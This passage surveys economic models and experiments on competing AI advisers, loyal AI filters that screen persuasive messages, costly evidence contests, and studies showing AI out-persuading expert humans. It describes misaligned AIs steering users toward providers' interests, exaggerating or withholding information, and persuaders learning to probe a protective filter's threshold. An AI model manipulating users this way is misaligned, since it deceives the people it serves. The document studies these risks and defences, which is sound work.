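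She also has to report her current estimates honestly in every round. In return, an aligned AI no longer needs to be able to teach her the exact best action, only roughly how good each option is. This is possible if her information and the providers' information are substitutes, meaning having one makes the other less useful. Her payoff then falls short of the best possible by at most 2ε, plus the loss from her mistakes, plus an estimation error that shrinks as the conversation gets longer.

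That last term shrinks very slowly. With two options and a λ of 10, it falls below 1, the full range of payoffs, only after more than 10¹⁹ rounds of conversation. Real conversations may do far better than this worst-case bound, but the theorem doesn't provide evidence that they do.

In the third theorem, the user tries out all the AIs and then deals only with the one that serves her best. She gets within 2ε of what an aligned AI could give her, with no assumption about how much she can learn. If she were doing worse than that, any provider could win her over by offering the aligned policy, and at least one would prefer that outcome. This seems the most useful of the three theorems because it requires the least of the user during the conversation, though she still has to judge correctly which AI serves her best.

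All three theorems assume that policies stay fixed. Collina and colleagues expect this assumption to become less realistic as AI agents carry more memory from one session to the next.

### How well real models fit the condition

If every developer aims at the user's payoff but errs at random, averaging across many AIs cancels the errors. Collina and colleagues derive how many AIs this requires. With two actions and two possible states, achieving an ε of 0.1 with 95% confidence takes 254 AIs. The calculation assumes independent errors, which is optimistic for companies that train similar models on similar data.

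They also tested the condition on three datasets. For ETHICS, a collection of moral scenarios, GPT-4.1 mini scored 1,000 of them under a prompt describing an ordinary person with common sense, and these scores represented the user. The same model scored the scenarios under 100 rewordings of the prompt, which represented 100 imperfectly aligned AIs. For the film-rating dataset MovieLens, the average human rating of each film represented the user, and 100 variants of a prompt again represented the AIs.

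With all 100 AIs, the best weighted average had about 52% less squared error than the best single AI on ETHICS and 71% less on MovieLens. When the weights did not have to add up to 1, the MovieLens figure rose to 75%. A simple average did poorly, and on MovieLens it did worse than the best single AI. Results were similar when the prompts described distinct characters, such as a utilitarian philosopher, a legal analyst or a fan of action films.

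The third test used OpinionQA, which contains answers to Pew opinion surveys from Americans and from nine language models. The best combination of models again matched individual respondents better than any one model did.

These tests measure average error, but the theorems require a small error for every action in every state. Most of the prompt variants were also attempts to imitate the user, so the results provide little evidence about AIs that work for somebody else.

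Simulations of the third theorem's game come closer to a contest. Each AI starts with the recommendations it would make if it had no rivals, and the user picks the AI that serves her best. The others then take turns making offers that are better both for themselves and for her, until none of them can. Collina and colleagues ran these simulations with up to six AIs, using two invented payoff tables and one built from MovieLens.

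One of the invented tables has three equally likely states. In each state one action is worth 0.92 to the user, but only one AI likes it, a different one each time. A compromise action is worth 0.78 to her and 0.70 to every AI. If she follows the recommendations she gets, the bidding can be worked out by hand:

- The first AI, on its own, recommends her best action in the state where it likes that action and the compromise in the other two. She gets 0.83 on average.
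- The second AI outbids it by recommending her best action in its own favoured state as well, which brings her to 0.87.
- The third AI does the same, and she gets the full 0.92.

With only the first two AIs the bidding stops at 0.87, because neither gains from recommending her best action in the third state.

In all the simulations, the user got at least what the theorem guarantees, and sometimes no more. In most cases, adding the second AI brought a significant improvement. Collina and colleagues report that when the condition failed, competition did not always help.

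### Many users and personalized policies

A provider usually serves many people with different needs. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) extends the third theorem's game to this case. A provider's payoff is a sum of parts, one for each user's action, and the condition has to hold separately for each user, using the parts for her action. If providers can give every user her own policy, each user does nearly as well in every equilibrium as she would with an aligned AI, but if each provider has to use the same policy for everyone, all users can remain uninformed even when the condition holds.

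An election can illustrate their proof of the second claim. Two parties each have one supporter and an AI that knows which of eleven polling stations is open. A voter gets 1 for going to the right station, 0.1 for staying at home and nothing for going to the wrong one. Each party gets 1/3 if its own supporter finds the station and 2/3 if the other party's supporter stays at home. If each AI must tell both voters or neither, its party gets 1/3 when it tells them and 2/3 when it keeps quiet, so both AIs keep quiet and both voters stay at home. With personalized policies, each AI tells only its own supporter, and both voters find the station.

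A new user can also harm existing users when all users share the same policy. In another example, a provider tells its only user the truth, giving her a payoff of 1. A second user then arrives whom the provider would rather keep inactive, so the provider stops informing anyone, and the first user's payoff falls to 2/3. With personalized policies, the original users keep their guarantees no matter who joins.

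This runs against the usual worry about personalized persuasion only because the persuaders compete. Collina and colleagues note that earlier work found a lone persuader can use private messages to exploit each receiver separately. A pitch written just for the homeowner is therefore safer for her if a rival with suitable aims can also write to her.

Shared policies can still work if each provider's payoff is a weighted sum of the users' payoffs and some policy, such as telling everything, is best for every user. A user can then lose at most 2ε divided by the largest weight that any provider puts on her payoff. On OpinionQA, with demographic groups as users and language models as providers, the inverse of that weight for the worst-served group was about 7 with the best single model and over 10,000 with the worst. Even at 7, an ε of 0.05 would allow a loss of 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. Adding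 one or two models cut that inverse by orders of magnitude on average. The condition for personalized policies was easier to meet, but some groups were still harder to match than others. Among the political groups, very conservative respondents were the hardest to match.

### Two opposed principals

The theorems give no guarantee when each AI cares only about which action the user takes, because any weighted average of the AIs' payoffs then depends on the action alone. For example, a judge's payoff from convicting is 1 if the defendant is guilty and 0 if not, so any single number for "convict" must be off by at least 1/2 in one of the two states. The loss the theorems allow, 2ε, is therefore at least 1, which is as large as the judge's maximum payoff.

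When providers want different things, the contest may still turn out well, depending on what each side can show. Two lawyers who can investigate the same question reveal everything, whereas the sellers studied by Teja and colleagues, each limited to its own product, exaggerate.

A small, balanced interest in the truth changes this. Suppose each lawyer's AI gets 1 for the verdict it wants and a bonus of 0.01 if that verdict is correct. Together the two AIs get 1, plus 0.01 if the verdict is correct. The first and third theorems also hold for weights that add up to more than 1, so a weight of 100 on each AI satisfies the condition exactly. But if the prosecutor's AI gets a bonus of 0.02 while the defence's stays at 0.01, even the best weights leave an error of about 1/6. The guarantee is then about 0.67, less than the 0.7 a judge gets by acquitting everyone when 30% of defendants are guilty.

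If the user has a loyal AI that knows everything her opponent's AI knows, the condition holds trivially because all the weight goes on the loyal AI, which tells her what to do.

The problem is harder when the user's loyal AI knows less than the others. The argument behind the theorems requires every AI with a positive weight to be able to tell the user her best action, and a less informed AI can't do that. If she relies on informed AIs instead, the only one may be her opponent's. Collina and colleagues allow providers to know different things, but they compare the user's result only with what an aligned AI could do using information that all the providers counted toward the condition have. If only the loyal AI counts, she is guaranteed only what it could have told her by itself.

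Suppose a heat pump suits a house only if the house is well insulated and the pump can cope with the cold at that site. Each condition holds for 60% of houses, independently of the other, so heat pumps suit 36%. The homeowner's AI has data only on the insulation, while the company's AI has data on both conditions. With no advice, homeowners never buy and are right 64% of the time. With advice from their own AIs, owners of insulated houses buy, because a heat pump has a 60% chance of suiting them, and 76% of all decisions are right. If the company's AI shared its data, every decision would be right, but the share of homeowners who buy would fall from 60% to 36%.

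### What a lone misaligned AI leaves to the user

When only the opponent's AI knows a fact, the user faces a single persuader. *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees* (Yachbes and Tardos, 2026) calculates the most a user can gain from such a persuader. In its model, the user's goal is to answer as many of n yes-or-no questions correctly as possible, and the AI's goal is to get her to answer yes as often as possible. The model fits a store's AI that recommends n products to a customer, if each product either suits her or doesn't.

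Suppose she expects to get R₀ of her n decisions right without advice. Under any policy that is best for the store, she expects to get at most (n + R₀)/2 right, so at least half of her expected errors remain. She can expect to get at least half the decisions right by guessing, so R₀ is at least n/2, and she expects at most 1.5R₀ right decisions with the advice.

The proof starts from the fact that once the store has sold her everything that suits her, any further sale is a mistake. The store can guarantee itself a certain level of sales by showing her two lists of suitable products, the true one and a decoy drawn at random from the same distribution, without saying which is which. Each list is equally likely to be the true one, so she is willing to buy anything on either. The store's best policy sells at least this much, which limits how many of her decisions can be right.

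If each product's suitability is independent of the others', she gains nothing, because the store can exaggerate about each product separately, just as the prosecutor did with each defendant. Correlation helps her because the store may have to reveal the truth about some products when it exaggerates about another. In an example with six products, her expected number of right decisions rises from 3.1 to 3.9, and one of the store's messages leaves her unsure about two products but certain about the other four.

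## What a loyal filter can and cannot do for its user

A homeowner who faces a lone persuader still has her own AI. Suppose it is completely loyal but knows nothing about heat pumps beyond the company's pitch, so it can only pass the pitch on, shorten it or block it. Arieli, Babichenko and Sandomirskiy (2022) study such a chain in *Bayesian Persuasion with Mediators*. A sender commits to a policy for what messages to send, a mediator sees that policy and chooses its own for what to pass on, and a receiver who knows both policies acts on whatever arrives. The mediator can garble the sender's messages but can't add information to them.

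### Why a loyal filter passes everything on

Whether the mediator garbles depends on the graph of its payoff against the receiver's belief. If the sender's messages would lead to two beliefs, the mediator passes them on intact when the straight line joining the graph at those beliefs never falls below the graph between them. If the graph rises above the line somewhere in between, the mediator may gain by garbling the messages so that the receiver's belief ends up there. The sender's best policy still comes from pulling a string tight over its own payoff graph, but the string may now rest only on beliefs whose messages the mediator would pass on intact.

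A loyal filter's payoff is its user's payoff. The user's expected payoff from any one action is a straight line in her belief. She chooses the best action, so her payoff at each belief is given by the highest line, which makes the payoff curve convex. In the courtroom example, the judge's expected payoff is β from convicting and 1 − β from acquitting, where β is the belief in guilt, so the graph is a V with its lowest point at β = 0.5. If two equally likely reports lead to beliefs of 0.2 and 0.8, the judge is right 80% of the time. If the reports are merged, the judge's belief stays at 0.5 and the judge is right only half the time.

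Every set of messages therefore passes the test, and the filter never has a reason to blur one. The prosecutor orders the same investigation as before, and the judge is still right only 70% of the time. A filter that handles each message in the user's best interest as it arrives does not help a user who updates correctly and has time to read everything.

The user may still gain something without the filter's help if the persuader is selling her several products and whether one suits her is linked to whether the others do. If the links are weak, though, she gains little. Suppose every combination of suitable products is at least 95% as likely as it would be if the products were independent. Then, by a bound that Yachbes and Tardos prove, a customer deciding whether to buy each of twenty products makes at most one extra right decision.

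A mediator with its own agenda can do more for the receiver than a loyal one. In an example from Arieli and colleagues, the prior is 0.5 and the sender wants to move the receiver's belief to either 0.2 or 0.8. The mediator would blur those messages, so the sender switches to a more informative policy that leads to 0.14 or 0.8. Adding a single mediator never benefits the sender, but adding a second can. In another example, the first mediator would hide part of a fully revealing report if it were alone, but it passes everything on because the second would blur a partial report further. A loyal filter at the end of a chain, such as one behind a shopping platform's AI, puts no such pressure on the platform because it would pass on whatever reached it.

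A loyal filter can get around this by committing in advance to block evidence its user would want to see, or by having information of its own. It can also help a user who is short of time or misreads evidence, but the judge in the model has neither problem.

### Refusing weak evidence

*Bayesian Elicitation* (Whitmeyer, 2019) explains why a receiver can benefit from committing to blur the messages it receives. Blurring never helps when the messages are fixed, but a sender chooses them knowing how much will get through, and may reveal more when the receiver sees less.

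Suppose the judge's filter announces, before the prosecutor designs the investigation, that it will pass on only evidence that brings the belief in guilt to some threshold t or higher. The prosecutor gains nothing from weaker evidence, because the judge never sees it and acquits. The best investigation now brings belief to exactly t for a share 0.3/t of defendants and proves the others innocent. The judge convicts that share, including all the guilty, who are 30% of defendants. The correct acquittals are the remaining 1 − 0.3/t. The share of right verdicts is therefore

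0.3 + (1 − 0.3/t) = 1.3 − 0.3/t.

The judge decides correctly 70% of the time at a threshold of 0.5, 90% at 0.75 and 100% at 1. A threshold of 1 is best only if investigations can reach certainty. If the strongest possible evidence raised the judge's belief only to 0.9, a filter with a threshold of 1 would block everything, and the judge would again be right 70% of the time.

*Resisting Persuasion* (Tsakas, Tsakas and Xefteris, 2017) shows that the judge could not get the same result by attaching a personal penalty to convictions. In the paper's example, which has the same numbers as the courtroom, a regulator must decide whether to keep a tax break for an industry. Keeping it is right with probability 0.3, and the industry's lobbyists commission the analysis. Before meeting them, the regulator publicly promises to end the tax break, so that keeping it would carry a political penalty κ. The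 lobbyists then have to raise the regulator's belief that keeping it is right to (1 + κ)/2 instead of one half.

| Belief the evidence must reach | Decisions that go the persuader's way | Right decisions | Receiver's payoff if a filter sets the threshold | Receiver's payoff if a fixed cost sets it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60% | 70% | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 0.6 | 50% | 80% | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| 0.75 | 40% | 90% | 0.90 | 0.70 |
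| 1 | 30% | 100% | 1.00 | 0.70 |

With a cost of 0.5, the regulator is right 90% of the time but incurs that cost in 40% of cases, which cancels the whole gain. The same happens at every level of cost, because the lobbyists supply just enough evidence to make the regulator indifferent once the cost is counted. The regulator ends up only as well off as if it had always ended the tax break. A filter raises the standard of evidence without changing what the decision is worth. If the filter sets a threshold of 0.75, a judge who would have convicted at one half gains from the stronger evidence.

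Random costs do help. Suppose the regulator asks for legal advice that will arrive after the lobbyists have designed their analysis, and that is equally likely to impose no cost or a cost of 1 on keeping the tax break. Evidence that brings belief to one half can do so in 60% of cases, but it succeeds only when there is no cost, so it wins in 30%. Complete evidence also wins in 30% of cases, because it succeeds whether or not there is a cost. Tsakas and colleagues assume that indifferent lobbyists choose what the regulator prefers, which here is complete evidence, and a slightly higher chance of the cost would make the lobbyists prefer it too. The regulator is then always right and bears the cost in 15% of cases, for a payoff of 0.85. The best distribution has no cost half the time and otherwise spreads the cost evenly between 0 and 1, which raises the payoff to 0.925. The lobbyists have to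 prepare for the highest cost, and the regulator keeps the difference whenever the actual cost is lower.

Noise that affects good and bad evidence alike is less useful than the threshold, which works because the filter blocks evidence according to its strength. *Noisy Persuasion* (Tsakas and Tsakas, 2021) studies a sender whose messages pass through a noisy channel, and Tsakas and colleagues note that such noise can lead the sender to choose a more informative signal. This happens in the courtroom example, but the judge doesn't benefit. If the only possible reports are "guilty" and "innocent" and one in ten flips at random, the prosecutor's best investigation incriminates 36% of the innocent instead of 43%. Convictions fall to 54%, but the judge is still right 70% of the time.

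### A filter with information of its own

The homeowner's AI may also know something about her house, or be able to look it up. *Mediated (Anti)Persuasive Communication* (Murra-Anton and Serrano, 2023) models a sponsor who wants the public to approve a bill, and news media that research the evidence themselves and advise the public loyally. In this model, the public benefits exactly as much as it would from the media's research without the sponsor, so it gains nothing if that research is too weak to change its decision by itself.

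In the courtroom example, suppose the filter runs its own test on each defendant, with errors independent of the prosecutor's. If the prosecutor expects the filter, a test that is right 60% of the time can't overturn a prior of 0.3, so the judge is still right 70% of the time. A test that is right 80% of the time raises the judge's accuracy to 80%. If the prosecutor doesn't expect the filter, the judge is right 76% of the time with the weaker test and 88% with the stronger one.

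The result depends on timing. In Murra-Anton and Serrano's main model, the sponsor and the media set their rules at the same time, so the media's rule can respond to the sponsor's message but not to the rule that produced it. Whatever the media's rule is, the sponsor does best to send the message most likely to bring approval, whether the bill is good or bad, so its messages can't improve on the media's research.

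If the prosecutor openly commits first, as in the standard model, even the 60% test becomes valuable. The prosecutor now wants a "guilty" report strong enough that the judge still convicts after a contrary test result. The report has to raise the judge's belief in guilt to 0.6, because the contrary result then lowers it to exactly one half. A threshold of 0.6 would produce the same investigation, and the judge is right 80% of the time, although the filter has committed to nothing.

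A more accurate test can then make the judge worse off. If the test is right 70% of the time, the prosecutor aims for a belief of 0.7 and the judge is right 87% of the time. If the test is right 71% of the time, the judge's accuracy drops to 71%. Reports strong enough to withstand a contrary result from this test would bring convictions in 42.3% of cases, but the prosecutor can get 42.6% by revealing almost nothing and relying on the test's mistakes to get innocent people convicted.

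*Bayesian Persuasion With Costly Information Acquisition* (Matysková and Montes, 2021) discusses a finding by Bizzotto, Rüdiger and Vigier that a receiver who can buy a test of fixed accuracy may prefer to commit to a less accurate one, because the persuader exploits the fact that the accuracy is fixed. Matysková and Montes study a receiver who can buy any amount and kind of information at a price. In equilibrium she buys none, because the persuader tells her enough in advance that buying more isn't worth the price. With two states and two actions, she still benefits from being able to buy.

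When the receiver has more actions to choose from, easier research can hurt her. In the paper's application, the persuader and the receiver agree on which direction to act in but not on how far to go. A receiver more cautious than the persuader gets full information, however hard it is to do her own research. A receiver who tends to overreact gets less precise information, because the persuader wants to keep her from extreme actions. The easier her research becomes, the less the persuader tells her, since a strong hint might prompt her to find out the rest, and she ends up worse off than if research had been hard. A doctor might withhold details from an anxious patient for this reason if the patient could easily look everything up.

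Fact-checking also gives a filter information of its own. In *Bayesian Persuasion with Lie Detection* (Min and Ederer, 2025), a detector flags each false statement with a known probability and never flags a true one. If the detector is weak, the sender lies more often and nobody's payoff changes. With the courtroom's numbers, this holds until the detector is strong enough to catch four lies in seven. At that point the prosecutor calls every defendant guilty, and the judge, who convicts whenever no flag appears, is still right only 70% of the time.

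Better detectors help the judge, but less than one might expect. If the detector catches 80% of lies and the prosecutor keeps calling everyone guilty, the judge is right 86% of the time. The prosecutor can lower this to 83% by calling more than half of the guilty defendants "innocent". A defendant reported "innocent" without a flag is then equally likely to be guilty or innocent, and the judge convicts. Min and Ederer also find that detection doesn't change payoffs when the sender has more messages to choose from, and that better detection can even harm the receiver if the sender's commitment is only partial.

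A filter's ability to add information matters even more if its aim is to defeat the persuader. *Constructive versus Toxic Argumentation in Debates* (Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk, 2024) compares two kinds of debate in which the second speaker responds to the first. When the speakers' interests are fully opposed, the audience learns the truth if the second speaker can add information, as in the trial with two lawyers, but learns nothing if the second speaker can only obscure what the first revealed. A defence lawyer who controlled what reached the judge would block every report, and the judge would acquit everyone. A homeowner's AI that was judged by how many sales it prevented would likewise block every message from the seller, even when a heat pump suits her house.

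### Keeping the rule, and making it known

To enforce the threshold, the filter must withhold evidence that would help its user. Suppose the threshold is 0.75 and the prosecutor orders an investigation that brings belief only to 0.74. The judge is right 70% of the time if the filter blocks the reports and 89% of the time if it lets them through, so a loyal filter that is free to reconsider would let them through. The prosecutor could then try 0.73, and so on down to one half, where blocking the reports no longer makes the judge less accurate.

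Whitmeyer's main example shows how a go-between can guard against manipulation. A chief operating officer must decide whether to close a branch that is viable with probability 2/3. The branch manager knows whether it is viable and chooses whether to buy new equipment. Keeping the branch open is worth 2 to the manager, and making the right investment for its condition is worth 1. If the officer can see the investment, the manager of a failing branch invests to make it look healthy. The officer therefore learns nothing, keeps every branch open and is right two thirds of the time.

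Now a middle manager sees the investment instead, and reports "bad" for half of the branches that didn't invest and "fine" for all the others. The branch manager of a failing branch gets 2 by investing wrongly and staying open, and 2 on average by not investing, so he or she loses nothing by being honest. The officer closes the branches reported as "bad" and is right five times in six. If the officer could see the investments directly, he or she would close every branch that hadn't invested, and managers of failing branches would go back to investing wrongly to keep them open.

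The officer doesn't have to promise anything, since following the middle manager's report is in the officer's interest. Whitmeyer proves that when the receiver has only two actions, the best go-between does as much for her as a binding promise about how she will respond to each message. Whitmeyer's senders, unlike the prosecutor, can't commit to a policy, but the threshold filter also works without a promise from the receiver. The judge is willing to convict on evidence that reaches 0.75, so only the filter has to be held to a rule it might otherwise break.

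The filter might resist more easily if it were stricter than its user. Suppose it counts each wrongful conviction as three times as bad as a rightful one is good. By Arieli and colleagues' test, it would then block anything weaker than 0.75 of its own accord, and the judge would be right 90% of the time. Such a filter isn't fully loyal, and this works only if its user doesn't replace it. Murra-Anton and Serrano suggest reputation as another reason to keep a rule, since media outlets that depart from their own guidelines may lose credibility. A developer whose filter serves many households has a similar reason. But a homeowner can always open the original pitch herself, and once the company expects her to, the threshold loses its effect.

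For the filter's rule to help the judge, the persuader also has to know it. A prosecutor unaware of the threshold would order the usual investigation, the filter would block all the reports, and the judge would acquit everyone. The judge would do no better or worse than with no filter. The filter's own information can work the other way. In Murra-Anton and Serrano's model, the judge does best when the prosecutor doesn't expect the filter to have it. A protective AI that relies on both a rule and its own information therefore has reason to publish its standard of evidence but not disclose what it knows.

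A loyal filter may not be able to hide what it can tell its user from a persuader for long. *Learning to Persuade Privately Informed Receivers* (Vurankaya and Topcu, 2026) describes a persuader whose receivers also consult a source it can't see, such as a review site that all of a platform's customers read. The persuader varies the strength of its messages and watches the receivers' decisions. At certain strengths the response jumps, and each jump reveals something about what the hidden source can tell people. The persuader's average loss from not knowing the source shrinks toward zero, roughly halving each time the number of rounds grows sixteenfold.

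The method assumes that the source never changes, that receivers choose between two actions and that the persuader learns the true state in every round. Working out the final policy can also take a very long time. Still, a heating company could probably find a filter's threshold in much the same way, which would work in the filter's favor. Each homeowner may buy only one heating system in fifteen years, but the company deals with thousands of homeowners whose AIs may run on the same model.

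A homeowner with a lenient filter benefits from her neighbours' strict ones if the company produces one study for all its customers, because that study has to satisfy the filters that most of them use. If the company writes a separate pitch for every household, it can send her a weaker one.

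## Unequal budgets and the cost of producing evidence

In the courtroom model, the prosecutor and the defence lawyer can order any investigation for free. When evidence costs money, each side has to decide how long to keep paying for it. *The War of Information* (Gul and Pesendorfer, 2012) studies campaigns in which two opposed parties pay to provide voters with information until both quit.

### A contest that lasts until one side gives up

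Zhou (2023), in *Collective Sampling*, restates the model simply. A voter wants to choose the better of two parties, A and B. The voter's belief that A is better starts at 0.5 and moves up or down as public information arrives. The voter chooses A if the belief ends above 0.5. At each moment, only the trailing party pays for more information, because the leader is already winning. The trailing party keeps paying until the belief reaches the point at which that party quits, and then the other party wins.

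Let g be the belief at which A quits and G the belief at which B quits. The final belief has to average 0.5, like any spread of posteriors from that prior, so A wins with probability

(0.5 − g) / (G − g).

Suppose a voter's belief that A is the better party starts at 0.5. A quits if the belief falls to 0.2, and B quits if it rises to 0.8. Each then wins half the time, and the voter, who chooses the winner, is 80% sure of the choice and right 80% of the time. Now suppose evidence costs A less to produce than B, and the quitting points move to 0.05 and 0.7. A wins 0.45/0.65, or 69%, of contests. The voter is right in 70% of the contests that A wins and 95% of those that B wins, or 77.7% overall. The voter's final belief still averages 0.5 across contests.

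A voter who knew the truth would choose A only half the time, so A wins 19 percentage points more often than it should. The campaign still helps the voter a lot, because without it either choice would be right only half the time. But more than nine in ten of the remaining mistakes favour A.

B quits sooner because it now has to push the belief further, down to 0.05 instead of 0.2, before A gives up. *Evolving Wars of Attrition* (Gieczewski, 2023) finds the same pattern in a more general model. A party with lower costs wins more often because it is willing to fight longer and because this discourages its opponent. A larger prize has the same effect as a lower cost, so a manufacturer with a national market at stake may outlast a consumer group whose studies cost the same.

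### When the voter gains from a handicap

If a is the distance from 0.5 to A's quitting point and b is the distance to B's, the voter is right with probability 0.5 + 2ab/(a + b). The smaller distance has more effect on this probability. If a is 0.45 and b is 0.2, moving B's quitting point slightly further out raises it about five times as much as moving A's by the same amount. Gul and Pesendorfer conclude that voters may gain when the advantaged party's costs rise, because its opponent holds out longer even though the advantaged party gives up sooner.

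The table shows how big the gap has to be for this to work. The values come from solving Zhou's version of the model for evidence that arrives as a steady signal with random noise. Costs are scaled so that two equal parties with a cost of 1 quit at 0.2 and 0.8.

| A's cost | B's cost | A quits at | B quits at | A wins | Voter is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 50% | 80% |
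| 0.2 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.76 | 63% | 83% |
| 0.23 | 1.54 | 0.05 | 0.70 | 69% | 78% |
| 1 | 6 | 0.13 | 0.58 | 82% | 63% |
| 0 | 6 | 0 | 0.56 | 89% | 61% |
| 4 | 6 | 0.31 | 0.62 | 62% | 65% |
| 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.03 | 0.83 | 59% | 89% |

The quitting points of 0.05 and 0.7 in the example above require B's costs to rise as well as A's to fall. If only A's costs fall, B is less discouraged and the voter gains.

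Raising A's cost helps the voter only when B is very weak. If A's evidence is free and B's costs 6, a tax that raises A's cost to 4 increases the voter's accuracy from 61% to 65%. Lowering B's cost helps far more. When A's cost is 1, lowering B's from 6 to 1 increases accuracy from 63% to 80%. Cutting both costs by 90% raises accuracy even more, even though B's remains six times A's. If evidence were free for both, the quitting points would be 0 and 1 and the voter would learn the truth, as the judge does with two lawyers.

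### Who has to prove the case

A burden of proof can raise the voter's accuracy more than a tax can. Suppose again that A's evidence is free and B's costs 6, but the voter will now choose A only if the belief reaches 0.75. A has to keep producing evidence until it does, and the voter's accuracy rises from 61% to 85%. If the voter puts the same burden on B instead, B gives up at once, A always wins, and the voter is right half the time. In this example, the voter therefore does better to put the burden on A, whose evidence is free. As with the filter's threshold, this works only if the voter keeps to the rule.

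Hay and Spier argue in *Burdens of Proof in Civil Litigation* that a properly assigned burden of proof reduces the cost of getting information to the court.

Gul and Pesendorfer also consider a party that privately knows more than the voters. If the party keeps paying for its campaign, that is evidence in its favour, and when voters hold a certain level of belief, this evidence offsets other bad news. But it is only good evidence if campaigning is expensive. If an AI can keep a campaign going for almost nothing, a company with a bad product can afford to persist too, so persistence is weak evidence that a product is good.

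### Paying to report and paying to lie

In the war of information, the parties discover the evidence as they go. *Strategic Communication with Reporting Costs* (Emons and Fluet, 2016) assumes instead that both parties already know the truth and can prove it at a cost. Suppose an official has to give a heat pump an efficiency rating from 0 to 100. The manufacturer wants a high rating and a boiler company wants a low one. Proving the true rating costs each company as much as 10 rating points are worth to it. If the official would choose 50 without any proof, the manufacturer proves the true rating only when it is above 60, and the boiler company only when it is below 40, so ratings in between go unreported.

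The ratings that neither party proves may be the most likely ones. If the probability of a rating rises steadily between 0 and 50 and falls steadily between 50 and 100, both parties stay silent in 36% of cases. Emons and Fluet show that the official may do better by refusing to hear one party. If the official listens only to the boiler company, its silence suggests a high rating, and the official chooses 80. The boiler company therefore proves every rating below 70. It stays silent in only 18% of cases, and the official's average squared error falls by about a fifth.

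Unequal costs do less harm here than in the war of information. If every rating is equally likely and proof costs the manufacturer 5 points and the boiler company 10, only the manufacturer ever reports. When it doesn't report, the official gives the pump a rating of 5, so the manufacturer proves any rating above 10. The manufacturer bears the burden of proof because its costs are lower and the official knows it could have reported.

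*Competition in Costly Talk* (Vaccari, 2021) models two senders who have conflicting interests, know the truth, and can lie about it to a decision maker choosing between two options. Honest reports are free, and a lie costs more the further it is from the truth. The decision maker would learn nothing if lying were free and everything if it were impossible. When lying is possible but costly, each sender sometimes tells the truth and sometimes exaggerates, and the decision maker makes some mistakes. When the reports conflict, she decides how much proof to demand from each sender based on its bias and its cost of lying. If the senders are evenly matched, she follows the more extreme report.

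Raising one sender's cost of lying also makes the other sender reveal more. In the war of information, by contrast, more effort from one party leads to less from the other. A fine for false advertising by the heat pump company could make the boiler company more honest too. By the same logic, an AI that made convincing fabrications easy for one company to produce would make both companies less truthful.

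### Gatekeepers in the laboratory

*Information Gatekeepers* (Brocas, Carrillo and Palfrey, 2012) tested a game closely related to the war of information, in which two adversaries could spend money on public information to influence a decision maker. As the theory predicts, people bought more information when their own costs were low and when their opponent's were high.

They made mistakes 15% of the time, and buying too much information (39%) was more common than buying too little (8%). They showed little sign of learning over 40 matches. This stubbornness helps the decision maker because the weaker side holds out longer than it should. An AI that calculated its principal's best quitting point and kept to it would remove that benefit.

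### What AI makes cheaper

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) compares AI with the people a campaign might otherwise hire. Its four experiments included 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to be persuaded. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with one of ten positions on British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader without being told which, and rated it again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

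The human persuaders had a financial incentive to try hard. The random online workers could earn a £10 bonus, and each of the other groups competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The tournament winners were roughly the best tenth of 1,154 online workers. The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues themselves and did about eight hours of paid research. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 such conversations.

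| Human persuaders | Number | Conversations | Shift they produced (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 132 | 1,108 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 993 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 1,030 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 1,081 | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 975 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

For the coaching, 43 of the debaters spent two four-hour sessions with the AI that had beaten them. They could practise against it, see how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the other person, and look up what the AI would have said in their place. Afterwards they wrote longer messages with more factual claims, but their persuasiveness rose by only 1.0 point, an increase that could be due to chance. Across the first two experiments, no individual's estimated effect was higher than the AI's average.

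The AI's lead over coached debaters disappeared when Hackenburg and colleagues made a version of it write about as little and as slowly as the debaters. The AI normally wrote 294 words per reply and answered in under a second, while the debaters had averaged 54 words and taken about 95 seconds. The restricted version's lead was 0.0 points, with a margin of error of about 1.7 points either way. The AI's advantage therefore seems to come from how much it can say in the time available, particularly how many factual claims it can make, whether or not they are true.

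In the war of information, using the AI is more like having a lower cost than having a better argument. A campaign that uses it against one that relies on people is in something like A's position. The comparison is loose, because no opponent answered the AI in these conversations and opinions on policy have no agreed right answer. The experiments therefore can't show whether the participants became better informed or only changed their opinions.

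In the fourth experiment, participants talked to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from the same firm, and could then give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised donations by 6.6 pence per person and the AI by 21.3 pence.

Most of these effects faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues resurveyed 2,782 participants from the first three experiments five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. After about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision. A side that wants a lasting effect may have to pay for repeated conversations, which again favours the side with the larger budget.

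### The price of a persuaded voter

A persuader also has to find someone willing to listen, and *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) includes the cost of doing so. In its survey experiments, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet were about as persuasive as videos and real campaign advertisements. In the first experiment, the chatbot and a video each raised support for a policy on immigrants' college fees by about 13 percentage points at first and about 5 points five weeks later.

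They then tried three ways of getting Americans to talk to a chatbot, and assumed that one conversation in twenty would produce a lasting change:

- Advertisements on Meta cost $199.74 and led to 55 conversations. With about five cents of computing for each, a conversation cost $3.68 and a persuaded voter $74.
- Advertisements that offered $1 for taking part brought the cost down to $2.64 per conversation and $53 per voter.
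- Hiring participants through Prolific, a website for paid surveys, cost about $2.39 per conversation and $48 per voter.

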